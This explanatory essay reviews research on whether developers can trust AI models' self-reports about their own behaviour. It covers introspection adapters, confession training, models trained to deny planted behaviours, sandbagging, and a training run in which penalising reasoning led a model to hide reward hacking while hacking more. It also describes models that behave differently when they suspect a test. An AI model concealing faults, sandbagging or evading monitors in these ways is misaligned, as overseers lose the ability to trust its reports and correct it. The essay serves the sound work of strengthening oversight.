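Developers oversee a model by auditing it before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how this work may become harder. Developers can also ask the model about itself at each stage with little extra effort. When the answer is wrong, the remedy depends on whether the model lacks accurate information about its behavior or has that information but doesn't report it.

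### Not knowing and not saying

Suppose a model breaks a company's rules in 30% of difficult tasks but reports 0%. If 0% is its best estimate, it needs better information, such as its measured rate, and rewarding honesty will not help. If it already has accurate information, the developer has to change what it discloses, since more measurements will not help.

Some cases fall in between, because a network can contain information that the model cannot use in an answer. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, asked four models whether they had been quantised, meaning that their weights were stored less precisely, for example in 4 bits each instead of 16. The models' answers did not consistently indicate whether they were quantised, but a linear probe could tell the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions apart almost perfectly from activations in the early layers.

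The models' replies contained almost no trace of quantisation. A probe given the text scored just under 40%, compared with 33% for guessing. Even models trained for the task identified a reply's source correctly only about 38% of the time when shown one reply at a time. A model could therefore learn very little about its own quantisation from its own text, however much of that text a developer trained it on.

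Training a model on its own unfiltered outputs does not, on average, push it towards outdated self-reports or concealment, but filtering those outputs can cause both. Filtering for task success can change the model's behaviour without updating its self-reports, and filtering replies by how they describe themselves can teach it to conceal what it does. Suppose the model breaks the rules in 30 of 100 tasks and admits it in 15 of those, and a rater rejects every reply that contains an admission. The remaining 85 replies include 15 violations that the model did not admit. Training on these replies moves the violation rate from 30% towards 18%, but it also moves the share of violations that the model admits from half towards zero.

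### An adapter that draws out descriptions

*Introspection Adapters* trains a single LoRA adapter that gets many fine-tuned models to describe what they learned. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each to have a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. For most of these behaviours, they instructed the original model to act that way, kept the replies that complied, and fine-tuned a copy on them. This is self-distillation with an instruction in the teacher's prompt, as in the owl experiment.

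They then attached one shared adapter A to all the copies and trained only A, reducing the average of

−log p(description of behaviour i | question; original weights, Δᵢ, A)

where Δᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made to copy i. Many of the questions were general, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. As A and the question could be the same for two copies with different behaviours, A could produce the right description only by making use of Δᵢ. In a further stage, a judge model scored the adapter's descriptions, and the researchers trained A to prefer accurate ones to invented ones.

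The researchers labelled each copy according to the behaviour they had tried to train into it, rather than the behaviour they measured. In one group, some copies never showed the intended behaviour in testing. Leaving those copies out of the adapter's training made no clear difference, so an adapter of this kind may learn to report what a model's training data demonstrated, even when the model doesn't act that way.

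The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours that they were also trained to deny. An investigating agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The guesses included the right answer in 59% of runs with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool. The adapter also worked on nine models that comply with harmful requests written in code. With five guesses per model, it identified the behaviour 57.8% of the time, although it never mentioned the code. On a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but it never revealed the aim they all served.

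False alarms are the method's main weakness. The researchers applied the adapter to two models that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners had trained to sandbag (underperform on purpose). Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of their answers described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of answers from models with other planted behaviours. The researchers had no harmless version of Llama as a control. When they attached the adapter to the original Llama, the answers often described behaviours from the adapter's training set that Llama did not have.

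One experiment comes close to testing a model's ordinary dispositions. The researchers started from a model that already had a planted behaviour, built all the copies from it, and never trained the adapter to report that behaviour. With the adapter, 8% of answers described the behaviour in one case and 10% in another. When the researchers planted the same behaviours after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%. Without the adapter, they were zero. This suggests that long-standing habits, which a developer may want to know about, are harder to draw out than recent changes.

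Even a very small adapter, with rank 1 and in only one layer, reached 69% of the full adapter's performance in Qwen3-14B. The researchers conclude that the information was already present and that only a small change was needed for the models to report it. On that reading, the models' earlier silence was closer to withholding the information than to lacking it, though they may simply have been unable to put it into words.

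### Changes that nobody planted for the test

Developers also need to know about the side effects of fine-tuning. For example, a company might unintentionally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ordinary customer-service dialogue. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, extended the adapter method to such cases. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

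The researchers gave every version 1,523 prompts in 13 categories of harm, and a judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with a harmful request. They labelled each version by how its average score differed from the original model's, for example "slightly riskier" for cyberattacks. The labels are therefore based on measured behaviour, none of which the researchers deliberately introduced.

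They trained adapters on most of the versions and nine of the categories, then tested them on other versions, the four remaining categories, or both. They also designed a new adapter that receives the output of the original weights and the contribution of the fine-tuning as separate inputs at each layer, so it can work on the difference directly. The table gives the percentage of answers with the right direction (safer, unchanged or riskier).

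| Test | New adapter | Standard adapter | Probe | Most common answer | Model without an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, new versions | 73 | 72 | 66 | 65 | 13 |
| Gemma, new versions | 61 | 53 | 51 | 54 | 29 |
| Qwen, new categories | 67 | 62 | 65 | 44 | 27 |
| Gemma, new categories | 61 | 61 | 65 | 45 | 23 |
| Qwen, both new | 56 | 47 | 45 | 48 | 22 |
| Gemma, both new | 52 | 44 | 47 | 51 | 32 |

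Both adapters did far better than the fine-tuned models without one, which scored below the 33% expected from guessing. But with new versions and new categories, which an auditor would usually face, the new adapter beat always giving the most common answer by 8 points for Qwen and only 1 for Gemma. In that setting, Gemma also scored below random guessing on a measure that weights the three directions equally (26.3 compared with 31.3).

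The probe did about as well as the adapters in several tests, and Yoshida and colleagues accept that these scores show no clear practical advantage for the adapters. Unlike a probe, an adapter can write an account of what changed. The researchers compared these accounts with reference reports based on the models' actual replies, and adding an adapter improved them in all six tests.

They also checked whether the answers depended on what fine-tuning had changed. In pairs of versions where one had become safer and the other riskier, they copied the fine-tuning's contribution from one version into the other. With the new adapter, the answer moved towards the correct answer for the version they had copied from. With the standard adapter, the effect was smaller and sometimes went the other way.

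Self-reports trained on labels of this kind may fail outside the training conditions. Izawa and colleagues trained one shared adapter on 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit models, and it learned to report each model's precision within about 600 steps. But it failed on quantisation methods absent from training, and even on a familiar method with one setting changed. It had matched particular internal traces to labels without learning anything general about quantisation.

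### Teaching a model to admit mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) worked on what a model discloses. They made 770 short conversations from 385 school-level questions, each with a true and a false answer. In each conversation, the assistant gives one of the two answers, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both the answer and the honest reply, so the model learned to make mistakes in this kind of quiz as well as to admit them.

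The test was very different from the quiz. The researchers gave the model a long task, such as booking flights for visitors, and a secret objective, such as using only American Airlines even though it cost far more. They told the model never to reveal the objective, then later asked it to choose between saying it had hidden goals and saying it had none. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having any. The trained model had an F1 score of 0.98, which combines the share of its admissions that were true with the share of secret objectives it admitted. The trained model falsely claimed a hidden goal in at most 1% of cases. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none.

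The researchers wrote the mistakes in the training data themselves, but training the model to make them still mattered. When they trained it only on the admissions, with the false answers supplied as context, it later revealed no details of any objective. The model's beliefs also mattered, as a version using hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong showed. Training the model to call its usual answer false, which was correct but contradicted its belief, removed most of the benefit, while training it to say what it believed restored much of the benefit. Training on measured rates might have the same problem, because a model that believes it never gives in would be learning to state a figure it does not believe.

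Training on behaviour alone can damage self-reports. In a control experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give the false answers without the admissions, and its accuracy at saying whether its answer was true fell from 99% to 72%. Guessing would give 50%.

The full method also made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow the developer's instruction when the user gave a conflicting one, with the rate falling from 72% before training to 61% afterwards. Because the secrecy instruction came from the developer's side, some of the admissions may reflect weaker obedience to the developer. A developer could leave the working model unchanged and use a trained copy only to answer questions about the working model's transcripts. This still worked much better than no training, but the copy revealed fewer details, and an innocent cover story in the prompt now misled it in every task.

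The secret objective was always written in the prompt, so the model only had to read it. The result is good evidence that training can get a model to say what it knows, but it is no evidence that the model knows how often it gives in to pushback. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ for objectives acquired in training, and that a model might pursue such an objective without being able to describe it.

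OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) adds self-reports to reinforcement learning. After GPT-5-Thinking answers, it is asked for a confession, an account of whether the answer followed its instructions and policies. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, without changing the reward for the answer, so the training signal comes from the model's own conduct. The tests used situations that tend to bring out faults such as invented facts and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring to earn reward). The model often confessed to faults that its answer had concealed, although training improved its honesty only modestly. Each confession covers a single answer, so even an honest one doesn't show how often the model commits a fault.

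### A penalty that reached the reasoning

An accident at Google shows why the two rewards should stay separate. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly also applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

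Over the training run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring did not use the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

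If the 26% rise was from 100 hacks to 126, the hacks the model didn't mention would have grown from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted only the mentioned hacks would have recorded a drop of about 10% while hacking increased.

Written reasoning is not quite a self-report, because the model produces it while doing the task. But a developer who penalised a model for what it confessed would create much the same incentive. Some models may be better able than others to respond to that incentive. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control the content of its written reasoning better than any other current model, and that the benchmark that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model.

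### Models that suspect a test

All of these methods compare a model's report with its behaviour in a test, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Li and colleagues mention that researchers have measured this suspicion by questioning models directly, but the answers are themselves self-reports. Suspicion alone does not show that the model's behaviour has changed. Still, if a model suspects a test almost every time, a developer has hardly any cases without suspicion to use for comparison.

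A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make a false report look accurate, as testing only in chats can. If a model breaks rules in 30% of real tasks but only 5% of tasks it thinks are tests, a report of 5% will match all the developer's laboratory measurements. Asking more questions in the laboratory will not reveal the error, because the same suspicion can affect both the behaviour and the report. The developer needs measurements from real use, for example from a sample of past conversations it has permission to review.

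Better self-knowledge could make tests less reliable. Izawa and colleagues point out that a model able to recognise its own computational state could behave differently depending on that state. If developers tested the 16-bit version of such a model and sold the 4-bit version, the model could in principle detect which version was running.

### Checks before relying on a report

After each round of training, the developer should measure the behaviour again and ask the newly trained model about it. Explanations of single replies sometimes stay accurate when behaviour changes, but reported rates and self-ratings often do not, as with the misaligned GPT-4.1 models after corrective training. With 400 trials and a true rate of 30%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough in most uses to detect any change that matters. The trials should cover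 each setting where the model will work, since a rate measured in chats may not hold for an agent with tools.

Asking a model the same question about a typical AI agent helps show whether its self-report is specific to itself. Suppose a model reports that it refuses 5% of medical requests, 10% of legal ones and 40% of those about computer security, and the measured rates are 10%, 15% and 45%. If it gives the same three figures for AI agents in general, it has only described the usual pattern, even though its report is close to the measured rates. It would probably give the same answer if a bad round of training had removed its security refusals. If the two sets of answers differ, the difference also has to be in the same direction as the measured difference between this model and others, because models tend to shift their answers about themselves in a flattering direction.

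Comparing across models is a stricter test. The easier version checks whether each model's answers fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour, which they barely did in the study of released models. The harder version, cross-prediction, trains a second model on the same behavioural records. If the second model predicts the first model's behaviour equally well, the records are useful, but asking the first model about itself adds nothing to them. The developer might then prefer to query the second model, whose answers will not change each time someone retrains the first.

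The remaining check uses behaviours and models that were not used to train the reports. Yoshida and colleagues kept all the model versions uploaded by one person in the same group, so that close relatives of a training model could not appear in the test. A test set also needs models without the behaviour, to distinguish a model that reports a fault it has from one that has learned to report faults whenever asked.

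Passing these checks is evidence that self-reports are accurate for the behaviours and settings tested, in the current version of the model. The checks take a lot of work, and running them on a known behaviour already involves measuring how often it occurs. Self-reports could therefore save work mainly on behaviours that nobody has thought to measure, where their accuracy has to be inferred from how accurate they were about other behaviours.

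### What an admission and a denial are worth

The case for using self-reports as leads is that an admission can be useful even if it is often wrong. It names a behaviour, and someone can then test for it. Take the figures for sandbagging, and suppose that 5% of the models a developer audits sandbag. One answer that claims sandbagging raises the probability for that model to

(0.05 × 0.330) / (0.05 × 0.330 + 0.95 × 0.158) ≈ 0.10

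which is enough to decide which model to examine next. One answer without such a claim lowers the probability only to about 4%. An auditor who took that answer as reassurance would have learned almost nothing.

False alarms are still a problem. If ten of 10,000 conversations involve a hidden objective, a method with a false-alarm rate of 1% will flag about 100 conversations that don't involve one, along with at most ten that do. A developer can manage this if a person or another model can check each flagged conversation quickly, but the flags would be a poor basis for any automatic penalty.

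Better training might make denials informative too. The F1 score of the GPT-4.1 trained to admit mistakes implies that it admitted around 96% of the hidden objectives. Starting from the same 5%, a denial from that model would lower the probability of a hidden objective to about 0.2%. If its miss rate of around 4% held everywhere, a denial would be real assurance.

The miss rate was measured on objectives that the researchers had written into the prompt. If training produced a disposition by accident, a developer can't count the misses without already knowing where the disposition is. Developers can test planted behaviours instead, but the adapter's results suggest that long-standing habits are harder to report than planted ones. The miss rate can also change without warning. In Google's accident, the share of unmentioned hacks more than tripled during one training run. A low rate in last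 month's tests is therefore weak evidence about a model that has been trained since, especially if what the model admitted could affect that training.

When a developer uses a model's self-report as a lead and trains away the fault it describes, the quickest way to check the result is to ask the model again. But choosing the version that no longer reports the fault favours models that have stopped reporting it as much as models that have stopped misbehaving. The developer can avoid this by choosing between versions on measured behaviour alone, and by keeping the answers to audit questions out of both the reward and the training data.
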